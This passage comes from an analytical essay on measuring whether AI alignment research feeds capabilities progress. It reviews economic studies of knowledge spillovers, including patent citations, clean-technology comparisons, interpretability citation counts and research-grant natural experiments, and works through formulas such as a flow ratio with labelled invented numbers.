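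Citations that run backwards in time pose a more serious challenge. Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2017), in *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers*, studied about two million US patent citations. In some, the citing invention came before the cited one, or before the cited one became public, so the citing inventor could hardly have learned from the cited patent. If citations cluster locally because inventors learn from nearby patents, these reversed citations should cluster less than the rest. But both kinds became rarer with distance at about the same rate, with an estimated effect of −0.091 for reversed citations and −0.078 for the others. The result held when the study excluded citations within the same firm and between patents handled by the same attorneys.

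Arora and colleagues suggest that inventors in the same place share background knowledge and therefore produce related inventions, whichever comes first. The same could easily happen in AI, where an alignment team and a capabilities team that read the same preprints and talk to the same people may develop similar methods and cite each other without either depending on the other's work. Researchers could run a similar check on AI papers by looking at citations to work that appeared after a preprint's first version, which authors often add when they revise.

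### Clean and dirty technologies

The closest precedent for comparing alignment with capabilities is the study by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, who asked whether clean technologies create more spillovers than the dirty ones they replace. As with alignment and capabilities, the two kinds of research serve the same industries, and governments have reasons other than spillovers to favour one of them. They compared renewable with fossil-fuel electricity generation, and electric and hydrogen cars with combustion-engine cars. The study included about 1.17 million inventions from 1950 to 2005, of which 15 percent were clean, and counted an invention patented in several countries only once.

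Clean inventions received 3.4 citations on average and dirty ones 2.3. This comparison is unfair to the clean inventions, which were newer and had had less time to collect citations, and it also ignores differences between patent offices. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues therefore estimated a model of the form

expected citations = exp(β × clean + controls),

where "clean" is 1 for a clean invention and 0 for a dirty one. The controls included the patent office, the year, the number of countries in which the inventor applied and the amount of earlier patenting in the same technology. They excluded inventors' citations to their own patents, and report that discarding examiners' citations did not change the conclusion.

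The study estimated β at 0.430 and reports this as clean inventions receiving 43 percent more citations. In this model, though, a coefficient of 0.430 means 54 percent more, since exp(0.430) ≈ 1.54. The advantage was larger in electricity (0.488) than in cars (0.347).

Simple counts miss indirect influence. An early paper on an obscure subject might receive only three citations, one of them from an invention that thousands of others went on to use. To capture this, the study adapted PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages by the links between them. The score r(i) of patent i is

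r(i) = a/N + (1 − a) × Σ r(j)/B(j),

where the sum covers every patent j that cites patent i, B(j) is the number of citations that patent j makes, N is the total number of patents and a is a constant that guarantees every patent a minimum score. A computer starts with a guess for every score and recalculates them all until they settle.

Under this rule, a citation counts for more if it comes from an influential patent, and for less if it is one of many in that patent's reference list. If a patent cites only one earlier invention, that invention gets all the credit the patent passes on. If it cites twenty, each gets a twentieth. Dividing the credit also corrects for fields where long reference lists are customary. Clean inventions still scored higher, with coefficients of 0.333 in electricity and 0.219 in cars.

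The most likely explanation is that clean technologies are new, not that they are clean. Accounting for the age of each technology reduced the coefficient from 0.41 to 0.35. Clean inventions received fewer citations than inventions in information technology, robotics, nanotechnology and 3D technology, but more than those in biotechnology. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also compared clean electricity with carbon capture, which they chose as a technology that is both dirty and new. Carbon capture removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of fossil fuel plants, and clean electricity had no advantage over it.

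Alignment research on language models is also newer than most of machine learning. If its papers receive more citations than the average AI paper, this may show only that people are citing everything about language models. In another check, the study compared clean and dirty inventions by 41,713 inventors who had worked on both, and the clean advantage persisted (0.336). Many alignment researchers have also published capabilities papers, so the same comparison could separate the effect of the subject from the effect of having a well-known author.

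### What a total count leaves out

However well it was carried out, this study could not measure how much clean research helps dirty technology, because it counts every citation an invention receives, regardless of the citing patent's field. An electric motor patent cited by ten other electric motor patents has the same count as one cited by ten combustion engine patents.

Counting all citations instead of only those from capabilities papers could reverse the answer for alignment research. Suppose that alignment papers receive an average of 20 citations, 18 from other alignment papers and 2 from capabilities papers, while comparable papers on other subjects receive 10, 9 of them from capabilities papers. Alignment papers are then twice as influential by total citations, but the flow of knowledge from them into capabilities research is less than a quarter as large.

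The 2017 draft of the clean and dirty study has an empty column for citations between clean and dirty technologies. It reports that clean inventions receive more citations from outside their own technology class, with a coefficient of 0.247. This figure is doubtful because the draft gives the same coefficient, and the same estimates for the control variables, for citations from other countries, so one set may be a copying error. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't isolate citations from dirty technologies, because a different technology class is often not a dirty one.

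The ranking method has the same limitation, but it is easy to adapt. In another version of the calculation, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues gave each invention a value of its own and passed part of that value back to the inventions it cited:

S(i) = Σ [s/B(j)] × [v(j) + S(j)].

In this formula, S(i) is the spillover from invention i, v(j) is the value of a citing invention j, and s is the share of that value due to earlier work, set at 0.14. To trace flow from alignment into capabilities, researchers could set v to 1 for capabilities papers and 0 for everything else. An alignment paper would then have a spillover above zero only if a capabilities paper cited it, directly or through a chain of other papers.

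The value of s affects how much credit a paper gets for indirect use. Suppose s is 0.14 and every paper cites ten others. If one capabilities paper cites an alignment paper directly, the alignment paper gets 0.14/10 = 0.014. Now suppose instead that only one later alignment paper cites it, and 50 capabilities papers cite that later paper. The later paper gets 50 × 0.014 = 0.7, and the original gets 0.014 × 0.7 ≈ 0.01, so fifty indirect uses count for less than one direct use. They would count for more if s were larger, and nobody has estimated s for AI papers. A study using this method should therefore report results for several values of s.

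### The matched test on alignment papers

To apply the matched test to alignment, researchers could pair each alignment paper with an AI paper of the same topic and date that is not about alignment, and then check whether later capabilities papers had used each one as a method. The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 alignment papers, capabilities researchers use 120 (12 percent). Of the 1,000 matched controls, they use 80 (8 percent). The standard error of the difference is

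√[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 1,000] ≈ 0.0134,

or 1.34 percentage points, so the difference of 4 points is about three standard errors. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise about three times in a thousand.

This design matches cited papers, much as Jaffe and colleagues paired university patents with corporate ones. Their controls for location matched the citing patents instead.

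The result would mean that, per thousand papers, 40 more alignment papers were useful to capabilities than similar papers on other subjects. That is a fair estimate if the alignment researchers would otherwise have written papers like the controls. If they would have left AI research, all 120 uses count, and alignment research could have contributed substantially to capabilities even if the two groups did not differ. Neither number measures how much faster capabilities advanced than they would have without the alignment research.

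The dispute over patent classes would also recur, because "language models" is a broad topic. Papers on training them from feedback might be used more than papers on, say, analysing their grammar, whether or not they were about alignment. If a closer match raised the controls' rate from 8 to 11 percent, the difference would fall to 1 percentage point, or about 0.7 standard errors, and the apparent effect would disappear. If instead the rates stayed at 12 and 8 percent but only a third of the papers had a close match, the difference would be about 1.7 standard errors, and the test would be inconclusive.

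Closer matching can also remove a real effect. If alignment researchers made training from human feedback popular, many of the controls on that topic exist because of them, and subtracting the controls hides part of their influence. Jaffe and colleagues had the same worry about firms that had moved to Silicon Valley to learn from their neighbours. No single level of matching is correct, so it is probably best to report results for several, as Kwon and colleagues did.

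### Why patents cover AI research poorly

This test uses papers because patents would miss most of the relevant work. Jaffe and colleagues noted that much research cannot be patented, especially basic research, which may create the largest spillovers. They listed ideas, algorithms and computer programs among the things that US law did not protect at the time. Software patents have since become common, but a mathematical method still can't be patented on its own. An explanation of how a model represents false statements would be hard to patent.

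Even when researchers could patent a method, they may have no reason to. A firm may prefer to keep a training technique secret if rivals cannot discover it by using the finished product. Many alignment researchers want other developers to adopt their methods, so they publish them in preprints or on forums, where anyone can use them. A patent database would therefore include some of the companies that benefit from alignment research but little of the research itself. Incomplete coverage mattered less for Jaffe and colleagues because they only needed a set of inventions whose later influence they could follow, not a measure of how much knowledge universities had produced.

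Patent citations also lag behind the research. Under current US rules, an application usually becomes public 18 months after the first filing, and citations to it take years more to accumulate. If OpenAI had filed an application for a method on the day it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the application would normally have been published in May 2024, more than a year after the release of GPT-4. Other developers would have learned about the method from papers, former employees or the product long before then. Economists can estimate spillovers from research budgets without citations, but AI papers are a much better record than patents for tracing a particular method from one group to another.

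## Citations from capabilities papers to alignment papers

There seems to be no published count of how often capabilities papers cite alignment papers. The nearest measurement is in *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024), which examines whether interpretability and analysis (IA) research, a field that overlaps with alignment, affects the rest of natural language processing. Critics had complained that IA research explains models without helping anyone build better ones, which would be reassuring to someone worried about capabilities externalities.

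### Who cites interpretability research

Mosbach and colleagues started with 9,248 papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing. They used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to add every paper that cites or is cited by one of these. The resulting graph contains 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

To separate citations within a subject from those outside it, Mosbach and colleagues needed a subject for every paper. Papers at the conferences they studied belong to tracks, such as machine translation or interpretability and analysis (IA). For papers from elsewhere, they trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract, choosing among eleven tracks and "other". Its F1 score was 0.61, partly because many papers would suit several tracks. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's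 labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) When tested only on whether a paper is IA research, the classifier recognized 82 of 105 IA papers that researchers had suggested (78.1 percent) and was right about 488 of 556 papers that two members of the team had read (87.8 percent).

Every one of those 556 papers that the classifier labelled as IA was IA, but it found only 42 percent of the IA papers. All 68 of its errors were IA papers that it put in other categories. Mosbach and colleagues consider their results conservative for this reason. But the errors probably inflate the share of citations that come from outside IA, because when a misfiled IA paper cites another IA paper, the citation looks as if it came from outside.

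They also repeated the count using only conference papers with known tracks, which avoids the problem. IA papers had 2,283 citations in this smaller graph, of which 846 came from other IA papers and the remaining 63 percent from outside IA. But IA papers were only about 7 percent of the papers with known tracks, so on average they still cited IA work far more often than other papers did. In the full graph, IA ranked roughly in the middle of the tracks for how much its papers cited one another.

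How often non-IA papers cited IA papers varied a lot by subject. In the smaller graph, 11.2 percent of references from papers in the large language models track went to IA papers, compared with 1.3 percent for sentiment analysis (detecting opinions and emotions in text). A random IA paper from 2023 had a 57.1 percent chance of having more total citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year.

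None of these figures applies directly to alignment research. Mosbach and colleagues counted any paper that seeks a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally, whatever its motive, including studies of which grammatical rules a model has learned or how robust it is. They also left out much of the interpretability work that alignment researchers do, because it appears at machine learning conferences, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or on company blogs such as Anthropic's.

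### What the citing papers took from it

A paper may cite another because it builds on that work, or because reviewers expect the citation. To separate these cases, Mosbach and colleagues used Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" label, which a classifier assigns when a citation appears to reflect real dependence on the cited work rather than a passing mention.

The label is based on a method from *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015). An expert sorted 465 citations between language-processing papers into four groups: related work, comparison, use of the cited work, and extension of it. About 68 of them (14.6 percent) were use or extension. A second expert checked some of the citations and agreed with the first 93.9 percent of the time on whether a citation was important (use or extension) or incidental (related work or comparison), so people who know the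 field can make this judgement quite reliably.

The classifier makes the same judgement from clues, including how often the citing paper mentions the cited one, in which sections, whether the two papers share an author, and whether the sentence contains a phrase such as "we follow". The number of mentions in each section was the single most useful clue. At a setting that caught 90 percent of the important citations, about 65 percent of the flagged citations were important. Among the 465, that would mean about 61 correct flags and 33 false ones. The shared-author clue could also cause false flags in a study of alignment, since the classifier is more likely to flag a passing mention when a researcher who has moved to a capabilities team cites their own old paper.

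Mosbach and colleagues found 456 papers from outside interpretability and analysis (IA) research with an influential citation to at least one of the ten most cited IA papers. They read the titles and abstracts and found that over 33 percent proposed new methods. Some proposed new ways of using worked examples in a prompt and cited an analysis of how models use such examples. Others proposed methods for reducing bias and cited datasets that test for stereotypes.

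This is decent evidence that IA research sometimes contributes to new methods. The 456 papers were sampled only because they seemed to depend on IA research, so the result does not mean that a third of new methods depend on it. There was also no comparison group, and perhaps a third of the papers influenced by machine translation research propose new methods too. Some of the 456 were probably IA papers themselves, since the 68 misfiled papers came from these 456 and 50 others.

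Mosbach and colleagues also checked what had influenced the 50 most cited papers outside IA, and found that 22 had an influential citation to an IA paper. They conclude that the most influential outside work acknowledges IA findings but is probably not driven by them. They also found that researchers mostly cite the leading IA papers as background, but cite the leading papers overall mostly for their methods.

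The figure of 28 out of 50 is more relevant to counterfactual acceleration than the 33 percent, because a few widely used methods may account for much of the progress in capabilities. It is still weak evidence, because some of the 22 may have been flagged by mistake and some of the 28 may have used IA ideas without an influential citation. About a quarter of the 50 papers also introduced datasets rather than capabilities advances. The most cited papers tend to be old, too. HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, dates from 2018, two years before the conferences had an IA track, so there was much less IA research to draw on than there is today.

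### What researchers say about its influence

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in the field between March and June 2024, 61 percent of whom did not work on IA. Most agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without IA findings, but not that it would have been impossible. This is almost a question about counterfactual acceleration, but respondents did not have to say how much slower progress would have been, so someone who imagined a delay of two weeks could have given the same answer as someone who imagined two years.

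Respondents who worked on interpretability and analysis research, or read a lot of it, rated its contribution to progress lower than other respondents did. This is surprising, since one would expect researchers to be generous about their own subject. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may be judging the average paper, while the others mostly know the famous ones.

Among survey respondents who did not work on interpretability and analysis (IA), 60 percent said it gave them research ideas and 65 percent said it changed their picture of what models can do. Either kind of influence can occur without a citation. Respondents thought IA mattered least for engineering large language models, where 31 percent called it unimportant. For work on reasoning, 63 percent called it very important. About 41 percent of the respondents were doctoral students and 20 percent were industry researchers,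 so the survey is weak evidence about the teams that train the largest models.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which Mosbach co-wrote, takes the earlier results to mean that interpretability's influence is mainly conceptual. According to the paper, most citations of interpretability work do not credit it with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. The paper proposes judging interpretability research by whether it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made, which is a much harder test to pass than being cited.

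Much of the field does poorly by this standard. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer described the work as insufficiently actionable in 21.8 percent of submissions. Orgad and colleagues also point to a benchmark on which prompting and ordinary fine-tuning often steered a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

They do list successes, which they say are a relatively small part of the literature. In one, a robotics team estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed the robot's performance. The team then dropped the harmful demonstrations and matched or beat the best previous results with 33 percent of the original data. In another, interpretability findings inspired a new fine-tuning method. They also credit the discovery of induction heads, a mechanism inside language models, with influencing a later architecture.

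All three are capabilities gains. Some people who work on safety see such gains as a dual-use problem, but Orgad and colleagues count both better performance and better safety as success. If the field starts to reward practical results in this way, capabilities work will probably use more interpretability research, and citation data that end in 2023 will understate how much it uses.

### Links between authors

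Co-authorship is another way to trace contact between fields. Roytburg and Miller built a network of researchers who had written at least two of the 6,442 safety and ethics papers in their collection, linking those who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1 percent were within the same community. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the community labels were shuffled at random. Most of the contact depended on a few people, with the best-connected 1 percent of authors lying on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two communities.

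Roytburg and Miller removed capabilities papers before drawing the network, so their study cannot show whether safety research is similarly cut off from capabilities research. Someone who had written two papers on safety and twenty on training larger models would appear only as a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because citations are a noisy sign of intellectual influence, but they acknowledge that their network does not capture passive influence. For example, an engineer who reads about RLHF and then uses it creates no link in the network.

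Anyone with the original 102,329 papers could put the capabilities papers back and count the people who publish in both areas. This would capture some moves between employers, but not moves to employers that don't let their researchers publish.

### The flow ratio

Total citations depend heavily on how many papers a field produces, so a measure of citation flow has to allow for the field's size. Similar studies exist for other subjects. *Inside Job or Deep Impact?* (Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues, 2017) judged economics by its "extramural" citations, those from other disciplines. It found that the outside influence of economics had grown, largely because of empirical work, although computer science drew mostly on economic theory. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared how much other fields cited AI research with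 how fast AI's output of papers was growing.

For alignment, the equivalent measure is

flow ratio = (share of capabilities papers' references that go to alignment papers) / (alignment papers' share of the citable stock).

The citable stock is every paper the capabilities researchers could have cited. A ratio of 1 means they cite alignment papers as often as they would if they picked references from the stock at random.

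To use invented numbers, suppose the stock contains 100,000 papers, 2,000 of them about alignment. Capabilities papers make a million references to the stock, and 15,000 of these are to alignment papers. Alignment papers then receive 1.5 percent of the references and make up 2 percent of the stock, so the flow ratio is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 alignment papers are about RLHF and receive 9,000 of the 15,000 references. A second team using the same data classifies RLHF as capabilities research, which leaves it with 1,800 alignment papers and 6,000 references.

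| | Share of references | Share of papers | Flow ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF counted as alignment | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.75 |
| RLHF counted as capabilities | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.33 |
| RLHF papers alone | 0.9% | 0.2% | 4.5 |

Relabelling 200 papers, a tenth of the alignment set, cuts the ratio from 0.75 to 0.33, although researchers cite the same papers as before. (For simplicity, this ignores the relabelled papers' own references.) Reporting the ratio for RLHF separately would be more useful than arguing over which overall ratio is right, because both teams agree that the RLHF ratio is 4.5.

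The stock also has to be limited to papers that existed when the citing papers were written. This matters a great deal because safety research is growing so fast. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro examined published 20,160 papers in 2025, up from 6,946 in 2020. Safety papers make up 3.1 percent of their whole collection, but more than half of those safety papers appeared in 2025, and only about 1.8 percent of the papers up to 2024 were about safety. If 1.5 percent of the references in capabilities papers from the start of 2025 were to safety papers, the ratio would be 0.48 with the whole collection as the stock and 0.83 with only the papers available at the time.

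Mosbach and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation of the ratio for IA research. IA papers were 6.8 percent of the conference papers with known tracks and received 11.2 percent of the references from the large language models track, so the ratio is about 1.6. For sentiment analysis it is about 0.2. People working on large language models therefore seem to have used IA research more than its size would predict, but the IA ratio is based on only 723 references and is not adjusted for dates. It may also include some capabilities papers, because in 2023 EMNLP had a single track for language modelling and the analysis of language models, and Mosbach and colleagues counted all of it as IA.

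Even a perfectly measured flow ratio is hard to interpret without ratios for other subjects. Researchers mostly cite their own subfield, so capabilities papers will probably have a ratio below 1 for almost any other subject. An alignment ratio of 0.75 would look high if the ratio for fairness research were 0.3, and low if the ratio for research on efficient training were 2. Matched controls, like those economists use for patents, would allow a closer comparison.

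A falling ratio can also mislead. If alignment researchers doubled their output and none of the new papers were useful for capabilities work, the ratio would fall by about half, even though capabilities researchers still used as much alignment work as before. The ratio might matter to a funder deciding whether to support one more paper, but the total number of uses also matters for measuring how much the whole field has contributed.

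### What the reference lists leave out

The most important omission is probably unpublished work inside AI companies. An alignment team may tell a training team about a result without either team publishing a paper. Companies also keep many details of how they train their best models secret, so the most consequential capabilities research may have no reference list. It is hard to tell which way this biases the ratio. The ratio would be too low if company staff use their colleagues' alignment work more than academics use published alignment work, which seems likely because staff can ask their colleagues how it was done.

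Citation databases mostly leave out blog and forum posts, but this problem is easier to deal with. An author who uses an idea from a forum post may link to the post in a footnote, cite a later paper that repeats the idea, or not mention the source at all. A study could search the full text of capabilities papers for links to the main forums and company blogs. It would also have to add the posts to the citable stock, or the ratio would be too high.

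Courtesy citations raise the count. A paper on a new training method might cite five alignment papers in an opening remark that safety is important, even though none of them affected the method. Many of the background citations that Mosbach and colleagues found may be courtesy citations, though background reading can also change what someone decides to work on.

Some ideas become so familiar that papers stop citing their source. Few physicists who write about general relativity cite Einstein's 1915 paper. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023) identified 343 physics topics that some papers mention by name without citing the work that introduced them. On average, the founding papers had about as many of these hidden citations as ordinary ones (a ratio of 0.98 to 1), but the paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 times as many. The more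 often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source.

RLHF is likely to have hidden citations, since any AI researcher will recognize the abbreviation. In the invented example, suppose the RLHF papers had one hidden citation for each of their 9,000 ordinary ones. Capabilities papers would then have used alignment work 24,000 times, and the flow ratio would rise from 0.75 to about 1.2. That correction is too large, because capabilities ideas such as the transformer, the design behind most language models, have hidden citations too. Doubling the count for every alignment paper would also be wrong, because the founding papers in the physics study were famous, with 434 ordinary citations on average, while most alignment papers have no concept named after them.

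A study could find hidden citations by searching the full text of capabilities papers for "RLHF" and for well-known terms from other subjects. It could also follow indirect citations. In three of the four physics topics that Meng and colleagues examined most closely, around 60 percent of the papers with a hidden citation cited another paper that did cite the original.

### Reading the citing passages

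Counting only influential citations helps most with the problem of courtesy citations. Suppose that 10 percent of the 15,000 references to alignment papers reflect real use, compared with 15 percent of the 985,000 other references. Alignment papers then account for 1,500 of about 149,000 real uses, or 1 percent, and the flow ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

A classifier would not recover this result exactly. With the error rates that Valenzuela and colleagues reported, it would flag about 16 percent of the references to alignment papers and 21 percent of the others, which gives a ratio of 0.60. Checking a sample by hand would help correct for these errors, as it would for misclassified papers.

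Language models can now read a whole citing paper, but their choices of which references were essential to it are unstable. *The backbone of science* (Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues, 2026) asked a model to pick out the references that each paper could not have done without. The model chose between 16 and 27 percent of citations, depending on the field and the wording of the prompt. Slight rewording often changed which references it chose. For language-processing papers, the average overlap between lists from different wordings was 0.30, so two lists of five references would typically share only about two.

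Papers nevertheless had similar citation totals under both prompts, with a correlation of 0.93 in language processing. But picking the same number of references at random gave totals that were just as similar (0.96), because any reasonably large sample of citations will put the most cited papers near the top. The flow ratio could therefore be stable across prompts even if the model was poor at recognizing real dependence.

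Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, had eight language models classify why one paper cites another, sometimes with the sentence containing the citation and sometimes with only the abstracts or the authors' names. Every model did worse without the sentence. The models correctly classified 64.1 percent of the citations that were central to a paper's argument and 71.2 percent of the rest, so they were less reliable on the citations that matter most here. Smaller classifiers trained on labelled examples beat all eight. The language models were small by current standards, and a frontier model might do better, but a study should test that before relying on one.

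For alignment, it would be practical to have people read a few hundred passages. A study could randomly sample citations to alignment papers and citations to matched controls, hide the titles of the cited papers, and ask readers who know the field whether each citing paper used a method from the cited paper, used a finding from it, or did neither. With 400 passages in each sample and true rates of use of 10 and 15 percent, the difference would be a little over two standard errors, so much smaller samples would probably miss it.

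Readers can also record whether the authors had an alternative, which citation counts don't show. Papers on training methods often compare several, so a paper that uses RLHF may also report how well a simpler method did.

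## Research spending and natural experiments

Much of what one team learns from another never appears in its citations. Economists can still estimate these spillovers by checking whether a firm's output rises after other firms doing related research spend more. Suppose battery makers double their research budgets, and a car company that has not changed its own budget then gets more battery patents. Some of the new knowledge probably reached the car company through papers, conversations or new staff. But a scientific breakthrough could also have caused both the extra spending and the extra patents. The best studies therefore rely on natural experiments, which are outside events that change research effort for reasons unrelated to its expected results.

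### Technological proximity and the spillover pool

A study of this kind needs a measure of which organizations do related research. Technological proximity is a number from 0 to 1 for how similar two research portfolios are. The economist Adam Jaffe proposed the standard formula in 1986. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the shares of one organization's research in each field, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the other's, then

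proximity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / √[(a₁² + a₂² + …) × (b₁² + b₂² + …)].

Suppose an alignment group does 40 percent of its research on reinforcement learning and 60 percent on interpretability. A laboratory does 60 percent on pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, and 40 percent on reinforcement learning. With the fields in the order pretraining, reinforcement learning and interpretability, the portfolios are (0, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4, 0). They overlap only in reinforcement learning, so the numerator is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The squares in each portfolio add up to 0.52, so the denominator is √0.52 × √0.52 = 0.52 and the proximity is 0.16/0.52 ≈ 0.31.

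An organization's spillover pool is everyone else's research, weighted by proximity:

pool(i) = Σ proximity(i, j) × G(j),

where the sum covers every other organization j, and G(j) is the research stock that j has built up from past spending. Say the alignment group has a stock of $50 million, and a rival laboratory with the same portfolio as the first has a stock of $1 billion. The first laboratory's pool is 0.31 × 50 + 1 × 1,000, or about $1,015 million. If the alignment group doubled its stock, the pool would grow by only 1.5 percent. A study of alignment research therefore has to put alignment spending in a pool of its own, or capabilities spending will swamp it.

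The formula also gives two organizations with no field in common a proximity of 0, so a group that worked only on interpretability would add nothing to the pool of a laboratory that worked only on pretraining, however useful its findings were. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, introduced a variant that allows for spillovers between fields, treating two fields as related if the same firms often work on both. If every pair of different fields in the example had a relatedness of 0.3, the proximity of the alignment group and the laboratory would rise from 0.31 to 0.79, though proximity in this variant can exceed 1. The variant might not help much in AI, because the largest laboratories work on nearly everything, so most fields would look related.

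### Knowledge gained and business lost

A camera maker's work on image sensors may give a rival useful ideas while also taking its customers. If the two effects cancel out, a study of the rival's profits alone will show no spillover. To distinguish the effects, Bloom and colleagues measured separately how much firms overlapped in the technologies they patented and in the industries they sold in. A camera maker and a medical scanner company may share technologies but no customers, so a link between one's research and the other's success is more likely to reflect a spillover of knowledge.

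They then estimated models of roughly this form:

ln(outcome) = β × ln(knowledge pool) + γ × ln(rivals' pool) + own research + other controls.

The rivals' pool is the same sum, weighted by closeness in sales instead of patents. To estimate causal effects, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research. A more generous tax credit makes research cheaper for some firms, which then do more of it for a reason that has little to do with scientific opportunity. The researchers could then test whether other firms that use similar technology benefit. They found that the knowledge gains were much larger than the losses to rivals, and that the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

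*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and enlarged the sample from 705 firms to 1,985. The table gives its estimates of β, the percentage change in each outcome when the knowledge pool grows by 1 percent.

| Outcome | 2013 study | Extended data | Extended data, using tax changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market value relative to capital | 0.381 | 0.324 | 0.102 |
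| Patents, weighted by citations | 0.417 | 0.284 | 0.269 |
| Productivity | 0.191 | 0.236 | 0.287 |

Using the tax changes reduced the estimate for market value by two-thirds but made little difference to the estimate for patents. Lucking and colleagues suggest that when investors become enthusiastic about a technology, every firm in the sector gains value and does more research, which looks like a spillover. They found that the apparent knowledge spillover in market values was 48 percent larger around the dot-com boom. A study of AI that used company valuations as its outcome would have the same problem, because enthusiasm for AI has raised both valuations and research budgets.

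To work out the returns, Lucking and colleagues multiplied the ratio of output to research stock in the median case, 2.345, by the estimated effects on output. A firm's own research had an effect of 0.015 and other firms' research an effect of 0.231, so

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) ≈ 57.7 percent.

The private return leaves out the benefit to others but includes half of the 0.086 effect on rivals' market value, because some of what rivals lose is business that the firm gains:

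private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) ≈ 13.6 percent.

The social return is therefore about four times the private one, up from just under three times in the 2013 estimates. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that all firms are the same size and have identical links to one another.

In his lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2023) lists several objections to the 2013 study. One estimate suggests that state tax credits mostly draw research away from other states, in which case the credits may change total research much less than they appear to. Another study found that firms pay for some of the knowledge in these pools, for example through licences, so the gap between social and private returns is smaller than it looks. This objection matters less for alignment, because capabilities still advance if a laboratory pays an interpretability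 company for a finding and uses it to build a more capable model.

### Natural experiments with research grants

Grants are closer than tax credits to how much independent alignment research is funded. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small firms. The grants ranged from $150,000 to $1 million, and the department invited proposals on particular technologies. Comparing heavily funded technologies with others would be misleading, because the department might favour technologies in which patenting was already growing.

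Some states add their own money when a local firm wins one of these grants, usually 25 to 100 percent of the award. Six states did this in 2006 and sixteen in 2017. Two similar technologies could therefore receive different amounts only because the firms working on one of them were in a state with a matching scheme. This is a good natural experiment as long as states did not adopt the schemes in response to changes in the technologies their firms worked on.

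Myers and Lanahan tracked patenting in about 10,000 technology categories rather than in individual firms. They compared the wording of each grant announcement with the patents in each category to see whether patenting rose in categories close to the grant's subject and in those somewhat further away. For every patent by a grant recipient, others produced about three more. Sixty percent of these spillovers occurred within the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from those the grants were meant to support.

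Myers's slides report that an additional $1 million in grants produced 2.94 patents, of which only 0.75 came from the recipients. The cost per patent is $1.33 million if only recipients' patents are counted, and $340,000 if everyone's are. The slides also report that following citations from the grants would have missed about half of the spillovers. If alignment research is similar, a citation study could find only part of its contribution to capabilities, although patents and AI papers differ enough that the figure of one half may not apply.

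*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used the funding cutoffs for medical research grants at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees score the applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above the cutoff are probably much like those just below it. Suppose ten applications on the genetics of diabetes fall close to the cutoff in one year. About five should be funded. If seven are, the area has received two grants' worth of "windfall" funding more or less by chance.

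Azoulay and colleagues added up these windfalls for each combination of disease, scientific approach and year. They linked them to patents by biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies between 1980 and 2012, including patents on similar subjects that did not cite the research. An additional $10 million led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Because they counted all patenting in an area, the figure accounts for any cuts companies made to their own research when the government paid for more. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, so a study that looked only for the intended use would have missed them.

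### Defence research and secrecy

AI companies keep much of their work secret, so military research may be a closer comparison than university medicine. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, went through the history of every large postwar change in research funding at five US agencies to find those that had little to do with the state of the economy or of science. An increase in civilian research raised business productivity, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. A 1 percent rise in the government's research stock eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. They found little evidence of a lasting gain from defence research.

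One reason may be that governments classify military research to keep their advantage. Fieldhouse and Mertens also point out that defence money goes more to product development and less to basic research, and that its benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. So the study does not show that secrecy prevents spillovers.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, reached a more positive conclusion about defence, using data on industries in many rich countries and on French firms. When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10 percent, privately funded research rose by 5 to 6 percent. To test whether one caused the other, they used changes in defence research that they could predict from factors outside the industry, as the version published in 2025 explains. The private research that resulted from defence spending also raised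 productivity.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that private research spending rose after an increase in defence research, but in their data the rise later reversed. Moretti and colleagues studied the industries and firms that got the money, while Fieldhouse and Mertens studied the productivity of the whole US business sector. An AI company might gain a lot from its own alignment team while its competitors learn very little from that team's work. The standard spillover pool would miss that gain because it leaves out an organization's own research. To measure it, a study of AI would have to treat a company's alignment and training teams as separate units.

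### Designing a study of alignment research

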